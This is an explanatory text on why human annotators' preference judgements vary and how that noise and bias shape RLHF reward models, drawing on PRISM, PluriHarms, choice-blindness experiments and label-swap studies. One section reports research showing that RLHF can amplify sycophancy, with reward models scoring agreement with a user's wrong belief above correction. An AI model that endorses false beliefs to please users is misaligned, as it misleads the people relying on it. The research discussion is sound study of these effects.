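### Preferences made while answering

Slovic argues that people often construct preferences while answering, instead of recalling ones they already hold. He borrows a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the third umpire's view best fits preferences about important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar things, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments.

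People may reach an answer by relying on the most important quality, ignoring whatever the options share, or thinking of new considerations that favour one side. What they do depends partly on the question, as the reversals between choosing and pricing suggest. In one experiment Slovic describes, 41% of people chose cleaner air over a computer upgrade but put a higher price on the upgrade. The experimenters had expected this, because people can give nobler reasons for choosing clean air but can more easily think of a price for a computer.

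Ana has probably never had to decide how to weigh a friendly tone against a mistake about stale bread. If she has just read a misleading article, she may care most about accuracy and pick A. After several curt responses, she may pick B for its warmth. Both choices could be sincere, but she held neither preference before she compared the responses.

Other answers may not reflect even a temporary preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. People's first answers predicted their last ones as well as their middle answers did, which would be unlikely if their opinions had changed gradually. On a question about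 the roles of government and private business, the results closely fitted a model in which some people never changed their minds and everyone else answered at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

### What repeated answers can show

Repeated judgements can help researchers distinguish these explanations from random error around a fixed preference, but the researchers also have to vary the question. Suppose Ana judges the same pair of responses many times without remembering her earlier answers. Researchers sometimes ask her which response is better, and sometimes which one she would rather receive.

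| Ana's state of mind | Verdicts match, same wording | Verdicts match, different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference with random error (picks A 80% of the time) | 68% | 68% |
| No opinion (picks at random) | 50% | 50% |
| Preference built from the wording (picks A 80% of the time with one wording and 20% with the other) | 68% | 32% |

A researcher who used only one wording couldn't tell the fixed preference from the constructed one. The same is true if she never varied the protocol, the preceding items or anything else that might shape the answer. Some influences are private, such as which sentence happened to catch Ana's eye, and a researcher can't hold them constant. If Ana's preference depends on these, her verdicts will look just like verdicts based on the fluctuating impressions in Thurstone's model.

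It is also hard to tell whether some people have no opinion or everyone has a weak one. In Converse's interviews, 13 in 20 people gave the same answer twice. That would happen if 30% of people always gave the same answer and the other 70% guessed, or if everyone leaned one way and gave that answer 77% of the time. When the two sides are equally popular, a third interview doesn't help, because both explanations predict that 47.5% of people will give the same answer all three times. Ten independent answers from each person would distinguish them, since about 30% of people would never change their answer in the first case, compared with 8% in the second. Converse did have other evidence that interest in a subject mattered, as people who had brought up an issue unprompted gave much more stable answers about it.

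Consistent answers don't prove that someone has a preference. An annotator with no view could always pick the response on the left, and would repeat every verdict as long as the order stayed the same. Two annotators can also each be consistent while judging different things. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. A developer who combined their verdicts would be mixing two different measurements.

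### Different scores for the same exchange

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of missing and constructed preferences in two existing datasets. One, PRISM, which Raj used to study scoring habits, contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 models. Participants moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect" and never saw the resulting score from 1 to 100 (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). The other, *PluriHarms* (2026), contains harm ratings by annotators in the United States, who judged prompts rather than model responses.

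The researchers looked for similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair of scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

Both figures include differences that people may have intended. Of the 136 pairs from PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses, so in more than half the person was scoring two different texts. The 673 pairs of scores from PluriHarms come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that four of those seven differed in harmfulness. The threshold is also less strict than it sounds. Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points because it is roughly one standard deviation of the changes in a person's scores. If those changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 32% of them will be larger than that,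 whatever their cause.

In a wider search in the paper's appendix, the rate for PRISM is 54% to 55%, and it is nearly the same whether the prompts must be identical or only loosely similar. PRISM participants scored responses from up to four models to each opening prompt. If many of the pairs in this search are different responses to the same prompt, a 15-point gap often just reflects a preference for one response over another.

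The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in which one person gave different scores to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores were 35 points apart on average. The researchers read each exchange and sorted the cases into four categories.

| Category | Researchers' interpretation | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The exchange gives no basis for a preference | 25 | 57% |
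| Constructed preference | There are several reasonable ways to judge the response | 14 | 32% |
| Measurement artefact | The person misread the response or misunderstood the task | 4 | 9% |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The person has a real view that is still forming | 1 | 2% |

In the most extreme example, someone said "Hello", the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the person scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 at different times. The researchers called these scores non-attitudes. A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54. They called this a constructed preference, because a reader could find the answer either balanced or evasive. A response that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1, which they attributed to careless reading. The one genuine but unsettled preference was about a model's agreement with a political statement,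 which got 63 and 85.

These percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected only cases in which the score had changed, and ordinary random error would produce many of those. If each rating varied around a fixed opinion with a standard deviation of 12 points, two scores for the same response would differ by at least 15 points 38% of the time. Those differences would average about 24 points and would almost never reach 90, so random error of this size can't alone explain the largest gaps.

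The categories also depend heavily on the researchers' own view of the content. Ghafouri and colleagues asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about an exchange, and treated a "no" as a sign of a non-attitude. The non-attitudes were all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, and seven of the eight factual ones. The researchers present this pattern as support for their categories, but they had assigned the categories partly by content. A person could also have a stable opinion of a greeting and not know how to score it. Someone who finds it adequate every time may be unsure whether "adequate" belongs at 50 or at 100 on a scale that ends at "Perfect", yet might reliably prefer it to a rude greeting.

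Carelessness could produce the same scores. Kirk and colleagues report an unusual number of scores of exactly 50, the slider's starting position. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print, including the greeting, contain a 50. Some of the repeats may also have appeared on the same screen, because after the opening turn PRISM participants always saw two responses from a single model, and short replies can easily be identical. Someone who saw the same sentence twice might have scored one copy and ignored the other. Kirk and colleagues also checked 44 repeats, which they selected differently. Most of these occurred within a single prompt and got similar scores, so the team attributed the differences to imprecise use of the slider.

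Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inattention can't be the whole explanation, because inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and judge clear-cut items consistently. They add that inconsistencies vary with the wording and type of content. This is a reasonable answer to the idea that a few careless people caused all the inconsistencies, but it is weaker against occasional lapses. Someone can pass an attention check and still rate a greeting without thinking, and people are probably least attentive to the exchanges that matter least. The researchers also acknowledge that having no preference and having a very unstable one could produce identical scores.

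PluriHarms provides a better test of constructed preferences, because random error alone shouldn't shift a group's average. Three of its seven pairs of prompts made what the researchers considered the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. For two questions about how to find weaknesses in an app, 22% of annotators had a gap this large, but the average scores were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3. The change in wording didn't consistently raise or lower scores, so random error could explain much of the gap between each annotator's two scores.

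The result was different for two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One had an average score of 79.6 and the other 64.7, and one annotator scored them 100 and 0. This difference in averages fits the idea that people built their judgements from the wording, but the prompts weren't perfectly equivalent. The higher-scoring one mentioned ignoring alarms, while the other mentioned maximising power output, which may sound more legitimate. In a small follow-up with 15 people and two pairs of prompts, scores shifted clearly within one pair but not the other.

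### Failing to notice a swapped choice

If people build preferences as they answer, they may not remember the result well. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with 50 crowd workers, who each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. After some pairs, the next page showed the chosen response and asked for a written reason. For four of the 20 pairs, it secretly showed the rejected response instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." The other response was no longer visible.

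Participants failed to object to 91% of the 200 swaps. Psychologists call this choice blindness. Johansson, Hall and colleagues published the original experiment in 2005. People chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of swaps at the time. In a later experiment on moral opinions, where people presumably had firmer views, they noticed between a third and a half.

Wu used AI models to trace each written reason to one of the two responses, and then checked the results by hand.

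| Written reason | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the response they had chosen | 9% |
| Described the response they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped response | 21% |
| Was too vague to trace | 35.5% |

One participant compared two responses to the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star, and chose the one that explained the link with Venus. The next page showed the other response as their choice. It wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, but the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". At least in cases like this, people make up reasons for a choice they never made.

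However, more of the reasons described the original choice than the swapped one. These participants may have remembered what they liked and typed it without reading the page carefully. Wu also counted a swap as noticed only if the participant explicitly said the response was the wrong one, so criticising it wasn't enough. Thirty-nine people missed all four of their swaps, while the other eleven caught 18 of their 44. Another nine hadn't objected at the time but described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards, so some people suspected more than they reported.

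The experiment shows that annotators can remember their choices poorly and sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with those choices. It doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, because nobody judged the same pair twice. Ana might pick A every time she sees the pair and still not object when a page tells her she picked B. The swap also happened after she chose, so it couldn't have affected her verdict. To find out whether the choices were stable, Wu would have needed to show people the same pairs again later and compare those who missed a swap with those who caught one.

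Many of the choices were probably close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. People have little reason to remember a choice between two responses that seem about equally good. Wu notes that professional annotation software often keeps both responses on the screen, which would make a swap much easier to spot.

Later research on choice blindness provides stronger evidence that people construct their preferences, since what they believe they chose can affect what they choose next. According to Wu, people who accepted a swapped face as their own choice kept the new preference in later choices, and false feedback about people's political answers changed how they intended to vote.

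Some AI judges also accept false feedback about their choices. Wu told fifteen models, without pressuring them, that they had preferred the other response. Nine of them almost always objected when their own written reasons were still in view. When Wu had them give only a choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Six models still objected almost every time.

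These results are a reason to be cautious about people's written explanations, like those Bansal and colleagues collected. The shoppers in the stockings study never mentioned position, and an annotator who writes that a response won because it was more detailed may likewise be guessing at their own motives. General statements about what matters are also a poor guide. Before using the models, PRISM participants rated the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy and safety, but these ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring a particular model. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may struggle to state their preferences in the abstract, or that some qualities, such as safety, never came up in their conversations. A written reason is still useful when it points to something a developer can check, such as a wrong date, even if that wasn't why the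 annotator chose the other response.

### When an unstable preference is still useful

Annotators can make many comparisons without constructing an elaborate preference. If one response answers the question and the other is wrong or off-topic, most people already have a standard for choosing between them. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that stable preferences probably support many judgements where one response is clearly better.

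They also agree that an unstable preference can contain information. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and training on it can be reasonable. In the Bradley-Terry model, this preference corresponds to a reward difference of 1.1, and a majority of 11 independent verdicts would pick A 97% of the time. This reasoning depends on sampling the right contexts. If A wins 90% of the time with the wording on the developer's form but only 40% of the time in the situations where people use the chatbot, collecting more verdicts with the same form will make the developer more confident of the wrong answer. If the annotator has no preference at all, more verdicts will approach an even split or reveal an irrelevant habit.

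People can answer inconsistently even when the trait being measured is stable. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) reports how 200 people answered the same questions two weeks apart. On a personality questionnaire, they gave the same answer to only 58% of the 44 items. Yet their scores on the five traits, each combining several items, had a correlation of 0.88 between the two occasions, because random error in the single answers largely averaged out. Consistency also varied with the type of question. People repeated 80% of their answers to a long-running survey of social attitudes, but only 53% of their choices in economic games.

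Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, argue that people construct preferences when a subject is new to them and develop more stable ones as they gain experience with it. They tested this by having 84 students judge unpleasant noises, which few people have views about. The noises varied in loudness, length and the number of points earned for listening. Some students only read descriptions of the noises, and some also heard them. Others chose between noises, with either an obvious best option or a real trade-off. All the students then compared ten new noises in every possible pair. Preferences settled fastest among those who had faced real trade-offs. In further experiments, making choices and repeating them also increased stability.

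By the same logic, an annotator's preferences should be steadier by their hundredth comparison than at their first. But users may not share those preferences. An annotator who has to settle hundreds of difficult trade-offs may adopt a rule, such as preferring whichever response has more examples, and then apply it consistently.

The assumption that annotators have a fixed preference and report it with random error therefore fits best when a prompt has a checkable answer and they know enough to check it, as with the question about Manchester United's record goalscorer. When annotators contradict themselves about a pair of responses to a prompt like this, the cause is more likely inattention than the lack of an opinion.

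Annotators most plausibly have non-attitudes when they compare stock greetings, acknowledgements or nearly identical responses. They may also have them when a prompt is too technical for them to judge, though in that case one response may still be better and an expert could identify it.

Slovic's account fits best when a response is good in one way and bad in another, as with personal advice, political questions and creative writing. People may care a lot about the answer without having decided how to weigh tact against frankness, or caution against usefulness. The evidence from chatbot ratings is still limited, since it rests mainly on a few dozen cases and a handful of reworded prompts. A rater's experience probably matters as much as the type of prompt. For example, a programmer may have firm views about how to lay out code but none about how to word a letter of condolence.

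## What inconsistent judgements do to a trained model

Comparison data usually record which response won but not why. Judgements caused by a lapse of attention, a liking for friendly prose or a preference made up on the spot therefore look the same in the training data. They affect the trained model differently, and the Bradley-Terry formula shows how.

### Random errors shrink the learned differences

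Suppose annotators judge as the formula describes, but record the wrong response a fraction e of the time, whatever the pair. If A would otherwise win with probability p, the data show it winning with probability

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

With a reward difference of 1, the probability p of preferring the higher-reward response is 73%, and an error rate of 20% lowers it to 64%. A reward model fitted to these verdicts learns a difference of ln(0.64/0.36), or about 0.57, instead of 1.

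| True difference | A wins without errors | A wins with 20% errors | Learned difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 1.22 |

The order stays the same as long as e is below 50%, because p′ is then above 50% whenever p is. Large differences shrink the most. However good A is, it can't win more than 80% of the time, so the learned difference can't exceed ln 4, or about 1.39. The errors also reduce A's lead over an even split to 60% of its former size, so a developer needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons to detect it equally reliably.

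These errors add to the ordinary variation that the formula already accounts for. That variation doesn't distort the learned rewards. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated it, which changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The scaling trend seen without noise still held, though less cleanly, and the researchers suspect that more comparisons are needed to average out the noise.

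Random errors can still reverse an order if some responses are harder to judge than others. Suppose A is better than B by 1, and C, a long technical response, is better than B by 1.5. Annotators make no errors when comparing A with B, but mistakenly reverse 30% of their judgements between C and B. The reward model then learns that A is better than B by 1, but that C is better than B by only 0.52. If nobody compares A with C directly, the model ranks A above C, although no annotator preferred A to C.

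### Systematic effects become part of the reward

A systematic effect adds a term b to the true difference d in the Bradley-Terry formula, as the advantage of first place did. When b always helps the same response, the verdicts depend only on the sum of d and b, so collecting more of them can't separate the two. Suppose response A, the correct explanation of stale bread, deserves a reward 0.5 higher than the friendly response B, but the form of the question adds 0.8 to B for its tone. The sum is −0.3, and A wins 43% of comparisons instead of 62%. After 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, which is too wide for the developer to tell which response is ahead. After 10,000, it is about 1 point, and the developer is wrongly confident that B is better.

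Showing responses in random order largely cancels a bias toward one position, but a bias toward friendly prose favours the friendly response wherever it appears. The reward model can then learn to score friendly responses higher, even on prompts that nobody judged.

Even a small reward bonus for one kind of response can matter. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) describe a hypothetical case in which distressing work makes annotators favour comforting responses. If 20% of verdicts come from people in this state, and it raises their chance of choosing the comforting response by 15 percentage points, the overall share rises by 3 points. A move from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to the learned difference in reward between the two responses. Hiring more people under the same conditions wouldn't remove this bias. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has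 measured whether such a shift occurs in preference data.

Later training can enlarge the effect. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, with strength λ, for moving away from the original language model. If training reaches its optimum, an extra reward of Δ for one response multiplies its odds against another by exp(Δ/λ). When λ is 0.1, an extra reward of 0.12 makes the odds 3.3 times as high.

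Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this process for sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. They assume unlimited comparisons, so random error doesn't affect their results. They show that if annotators favour agreement strongly enough on average, the learned reward does too, and optimisation then makes agreement more common. The reward doesn't always favour agreement when most verdicts do, because a few strong preferences against agreeing responses can outweigh many weak preferences for them.

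They also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. Picking the highest-reward response from a larger set made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. This is good evidence that selection amplifies whatever the reward model scores higher. It is weaker evidence about annotators, because a reward model that lacks the relevant information could also give the wrong answer a higher score.

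### Experiments with swapped labels

Wu tested the effect of random errors by swapping the winner and loser in part of Anthropic's public preference dataset, which has 160,800 training comparisons. Wu trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and one with 2 billion, and measured the reward margin, the average amount by which the preferred response outscored the other on 8,552 comparisons kept out of training. The margin halved when Wu swapped about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

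The formula predicts that a learned difference will halve at 15% errors if the true difference is 3, and at about 24% if it is 1. Halving never requires more than 25% errors. The smaller model fits this prediction, but the larger model's learned differences shrank less than the formula allows. One possible reason is that each model went through the data only once, so its rewards may not have reached their best-fitting values.

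Accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred response got the higher reward, hardly changed. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. Random errors should have this effect, since they shrink the differences between rewards without changing most of their order. A developer who checks only accuracy could miss a large drop in margin. But a smaller margin isn't always a problem. If every reward shrinks by half, halving the penalty in reinforcement learning restores the original balance, and picking the best of 64 responses gives the same result.

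The damage is harder to undo when it changes the order in which a model ranks two responses. When Wu swapped 30% of labels at random, the smaller model ranked 20% of test pairs in the opposite order from the model trained on uncorrupted labels. Swapping the 30% of labels on the pairs with the largest margins reversed 23% of test pairs, while swapping the 30% on the pairs with the smallest margins reversed 40%. Swapping half of all labels at random reversed only slightly more, at 44%.

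Wu takes this as a warning, since judgements are least stable on close pairs. However, the experiment swapped every label in the closest group. Annotators who can't decide between two responses would choose each about half the time, which would leave some labels correct rather than reversing them all. The test therefore resembles a strong systematic effect on close pairs, and probably overstates the damage from indecision.

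In a final experiment, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, used the corrupted reward models to pick the best, and scored the picks with the uncorrupted model. When half the labels had been swapped, the picks were no better than responses chosen at random. The formula also predicts this, because when e is 50%, every pair looks like an even split and the labels contain no information.

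Yet the corrupted model's scores for its choices kept rising as the number of candidates grew. The highest of 64 random numbers will tend to exceed the highest of two, so a rising reward isn't evidence of better responses. In the model trained on half-swapped labels, longer responses also tended to rank higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between length and reward. A model can therefore select responses for an irrelevant feature, such as length, even when the labels teach it nothing.

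These results come from small models, one dataset and artificial errors. The dataset also had its own errors, which Wu estimates at 10% to 15%. In the selection experiment, the uncorrupted reward model gave the final scores, so the results don't show how much people would have disliked the choices.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) used a larger, 8-billion-parameter reward model and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data. With half the labels replaced by arbitrary ones, the model still scored 76% and 63% on two benchmarks, compared with 53% and 45% when all the labels were arbitrary. An arbitrary choice between two responses is right half the time, so replacing half the labels is closer to swapping 25% of them than 50%. The scores also stayed stable when the researchers shifted the labels systematically. Such an error may do little harm if it is unrelated to the content of the responses.

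### When the test repeats the protocol used in training

Systematic effects are especially hard to notice when a developer trains and tests with the same kind of judgement. Bansal and colleagues tested their two reward models, one trained on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and the other on its comparisons. For each of 553 new prompts, each reward model picked the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B. Human annotators then judged the chosen responses against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Without selection, Alpaca's responses won 33.9% of direct comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. The table shows how many percentage points selection added to the win rate.

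| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared | Gain when people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |

Training on comparisons looks twice as effective as training on ratings if people judge by comparing, but no better if they judge by rating.

Bansal and colleagues plot a 95% interval for each win rate, but their claim concerns differences between win rates, which are less certain. If the verdicts were independent, the margin of error on a difference between two win rates from 553 prompts would be about 5 or 6 points. The 5.9-point advantage in the comparisons is therefore borderline, and the 0.7-point disadvantage in the ratings could easily be chance. The evidence that the protocol changes the result is the gap between those two figures, which is 6.6 points with a margin of about 7 or 8. The true margin may be smaller because the same prompts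 appear in every condition, but the human results alone are inconclusive.

Repeat experiments with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge found an effect in the same direction. With a different type of reward model, each protocol favoured the responses selected by its own reward model, by 3.4 points for comparisons and 5.7 for ratings. The pattern also held when the researchers converted the ratings into winners and losers before training, so the difference in training formulas doesn't explain it. When they instead trained Alpaca on the selected responses, the advantages shrank to 1.3 and 1.0 points. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain because all these tests used the same 553 prompts and the judge was the model that had supplied the training labels.

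This pattern would appear if comparing responses makes people or models give more weight to some quality. A reward model trained on comparisons would learn the extra weight, and responses with more of that quality would also do better when tested by comparison. The developer would then see an improvement whether or not the extra weight matches what users want. Ratings may be distorted too, so a disagreement between a test by rating and a test by comparison doesn't show which is closer to what users want.

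### Removing inconsistent annotators

Dropping people who give unreliable judgements, an obvious response to the problem, can change the resulting labels. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on PluriHarms, in which 100 people each scored the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The half of annotators they classed as less consistent gave scores 13 points lower on average, and across all annotators, inconsistency and average harm score had a correlation of −0.65. The researchers report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts.

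The two halves had different averages, which we would not expect if inconsistency were only random error around a shared opinion. Removing one half therefore changes both the opinions represented in the data and the amount of noise.

The 18.6% figure seems to combine two separate tests. In the paper's appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%) compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. Together these make 28, or just under 19%. Some prompts split opinion almost evenly, so removing a random half of the annotators might also flip some verdicts, and we would need to know how many.

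The measure of consistency is a bigger problem, because nobody scored the same prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues instead grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided that variation by the variation in random groups of the same person's scores, and counted a high ratio as inconsistency.

But prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. *PluriHarms* used prompts written to range from completely benign to unambiguously harmful. Someone who gives 5 to a question about protecting private data and 95 to one about stealing it is judging sensibly, yet this raises their ratio, while someone who gives every privacy prompt a 90 looks consistent. This could also help explain why the apparently consistent annotators gave higher scores.

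A flipped verdict isn't necessarily a correction, either, because there is no independent standard for how harmful these prompts are. The stricter half may be more careful or merely more cautious. In this dataset, more educated and more liberal annotators tended to give lower scores, while those with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits barely predicted how inconsistent people were on their measure, so filtering out inconsistent annotators wouldn't necessarily exclude a particular demographic group, but it would exclude many people with a permissive view of harm.

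Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the filtered data, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering improves one. Testing such a model only against the annotators who remained after filtering would favour the filter, because those annotators already share the stricter view.

### Training methods that allow for errors

A developer who knows the error rate, e, can correct for it without removing anyone by fitting e + (1 − 2e)p to the verdicts instead of p. If A wins 64% of the time and the error rate is 20%, the correction recovers the original 73% and a difference of 1.

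The result depends on assuming the correct error rate. If the developer assumes 20% but the true rate is 10%, the estimated difference is 1.44. Error rates are hard to establish. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset are noisy, far above Wu's 10% to 15% for the same data. Its estimates for other public datasets range from 1.4% to 47.8%. It also notes that methods for learning from noisy labels mostly assume uniform error rates, even though people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts.

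*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lets the error rate vary from pair to pair. It adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model without a separate reward model. A small extra model uses features such as the responses' lengths and how predictable their wording is to estimate the chance that a judgement is wrong. Training gives less weight to doubtful judgements and can reverse those that seem more likely wrong than right.

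With 40% of labels flipped, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way picked the preferred response 79% of the time, compared with 65% for ordinary DPO. But the simulated errors suited the method, because the researchers generated them from the same kinds of features that the method uses to find errors. They also flipped only pairs above a set threshold, so the errors followed a regular pattern. On UltraFeedback's original labels, with no added errors, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with the method was 73% accurate, compared with 68% for ordinary DPO. Its written responses were no better, with a win rate of 66.9% compared with 67.0% for ordinary DPO.

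Xu and colleagues assume that annotators first form a correct judgement and that something external, such as a distraction, then corrupts it. This describes a misplaced click, but not someone who builds a preference while answering, because that person has no earlier judgement to restore. The assumption could also be wrong about differences in taste. If most people prefer short answers and a minority reliably prefers long ones, the minority's judgements may look like errors that can be predicted from answer length, and training could discount or reverse them.

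Other methods filter out doubtful pairs. According to *PORT* (2026), one approach scores the responses with an existing reward model and drops pairs whose scores are close. This can carry over the reward model's mistakes, and it discards many close pairs, which a developer needs to learn about small differences. Protecting against errors can also hurt performance when there are none. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), ordinary DPO outperformed the robust methods on data without added noise.

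Correcting for random errors also leaves systematic effects in place. In the bread example, A should have been ahead by 0.5, but the bonus for a friendly tone put it behind by 0.3. If annotators also make 20% random errors, A wins 46% of comparisons, and the correction brings this back to 43%. The reward model then learns the annotators' preference for B more accurately, even though A is better.

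## How to collect feedback when judgements vary

Corrections during training work only if the developer knows what kind of error the judgements contain. This is easier to find out while collecting the judgements, when the developer can still repeat a question, swap the order of two responses or add an answer option. Each remedy addresses one cause of inconsistency and mostly leaves the others in place.

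| Cause | Remedy | Cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Hidden repeats to measure it, more judgements to average it out | Four times the data to halve the error | Anything that pushes verdicts in one direction |
| Scale use | Practice items and shared anchor responses | Training time, and agreement on the anchors' scores | Noise and ties |
| Order | Random sides, shuffled items, some swapped pairs | Almost nothing to randomise, one judgement per swapped pair | Noise in single verdicts |
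| Shifting weights | Separate judgements of named qualities | One extra judgement per quality | Someone has to choose the weights |
| No preference | "Equal" and "can't judge" options | Fewer verdicts with a winner | Preferences that form while answering |

Hidden repeats add little to the cost of collecting feedback. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) paid 300 people $3 each for a short tutorial and ten comparisons of chatbot responses, or about 30 cents a comparison. At that price, 10,000 comparisons cost $3,000, and repeating 1,000 of them adds $300. If 68% of those repeats match, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. With 20 repeats from a single annotator, the margin is about 20 points, so they are a poor basis for dismissing anyone.

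Anchors and practice items help people use a scale in the same way, but the experts who rated Chinese paintings still used the scale very differently after studying reference paintings. Comparisons avoid the scale altogether but require many more judgements. Zhao and colleagues collected 3,750 ratings and 45,900 comparisons of the same 150 paintings, even though they used only 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each genre. In their check, rankings from that many pairs had a correlation of 0.986 with rankings from all pairs.

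Randomizing which response comes first balances order effects between responses, but order can also matter within a response. In de Langis and colleagues' experiment, all the text was blurred and annotators used the mouse to uncover it, so the experiment could record what they read. They skipped the later parts of responses disproportionately often. A mistake in the last paragraph is therefore more likely to go unnoticed, whichever side the response is on. The blurring may have exaggerated this, because uncovering text takes effort.

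Asking annotators about named qualities prevents a change of protocol from silently changing how much each quality counts. Ana can say that response A is more accurate and response B is friendlier, and the developer then decides how to weight the two. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, cites work by Ivison and colleagues in which judgements of separate aspects worked better than overall ones. However, people who like a response may rate it higher on every quality.

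### What a forced choice gains and loses

Forcing annotators to pick a winner lets developers detect weak preferences with fewer judgements. If A is better by only 0.2, it wins 55% of forced choices, and about 400 judgements are enough for its lead to reach twice the standard error. If annotators answer "equal" a third of the time and otherwise choose in the same proportions, the developer needs about 600.

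But forcing a choice makes an even split ambiguous. Fifty votes for each response could mean that nobody saw a difference, or that half the annotators strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B. With a tie option, annotators would mostly answer "equal" in the first case but not in the second. Without one, annotators who have no preference must also choose on some other basis, such as which side a response is on.

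Developers often drop ties before training, although ties contain information. Zhao and colleagues fitted one version of their scores with Davidson's extension of the Bradley-Terry model, which gives ties their own probability. For a reward difference d, it can be written as

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + \nu}$$

where ν sets how readily people call a tie. If ν is 1, they do so 33% of the time when the responses are equally good, 31% when the difference is 1 and 18% when it is 3. Many ties on a pair are therefore evidence that the difference is small.

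"Equal" and "can't judge" should be separate answers. Someone who finds two explanations of a tax rule equally good has compared them, but someone who understands neither can't, so the developer should send that pair to an expert. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers change dramatically when researchers add an "I don't know" option. Some people will choose such options to save effort, and including a few pairs in which one response is obviously better can help detect this.

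### A design that would separate the causes

The studies so far mostly measure one kind of inconsistency at a time. To separate the causes, a study would need to have the same people rate and compare the same pairs, repeat both tasks later, and see some pairs in the opposite order.

Suppose 40 annotators judge 400 pairs of responses. Five people judge each pair, so each person judges 50 pairs. They compare the responses in each of their pairs twice, two weeks apart, and for half the pairs the responses swap sides the second time. In other sessions, they rate each response alone from 0 to 100, also twice. The fine scale keeps ties rare, and the comparisons have no tie option. The results in the table are invented.

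| Contrast | What it estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same comparison, same order | Random variation in comparisons | 78% match |
| Same comparison, sides swapped | Random variation plus position | 77% match |
| Wins for the response shown first | Position | 55%, compared with 50% for no effect |
| First and second round of ratings | Random variation in ratings | Same winner in 66% |
| One person's comparisons and ratings | Protocol, after allowing for random variation | Same winner in 62% |
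| Wins for the more accurate response when the other has better style | Shift in weights | 62% in comparisons, 42% in ratings |
| Ana's and Ben's average scores for the same responses | Scale use | 68 and 54 |
| Two people's comparisons, same order | Differences in taste, after allowing for random variation | 70% match |

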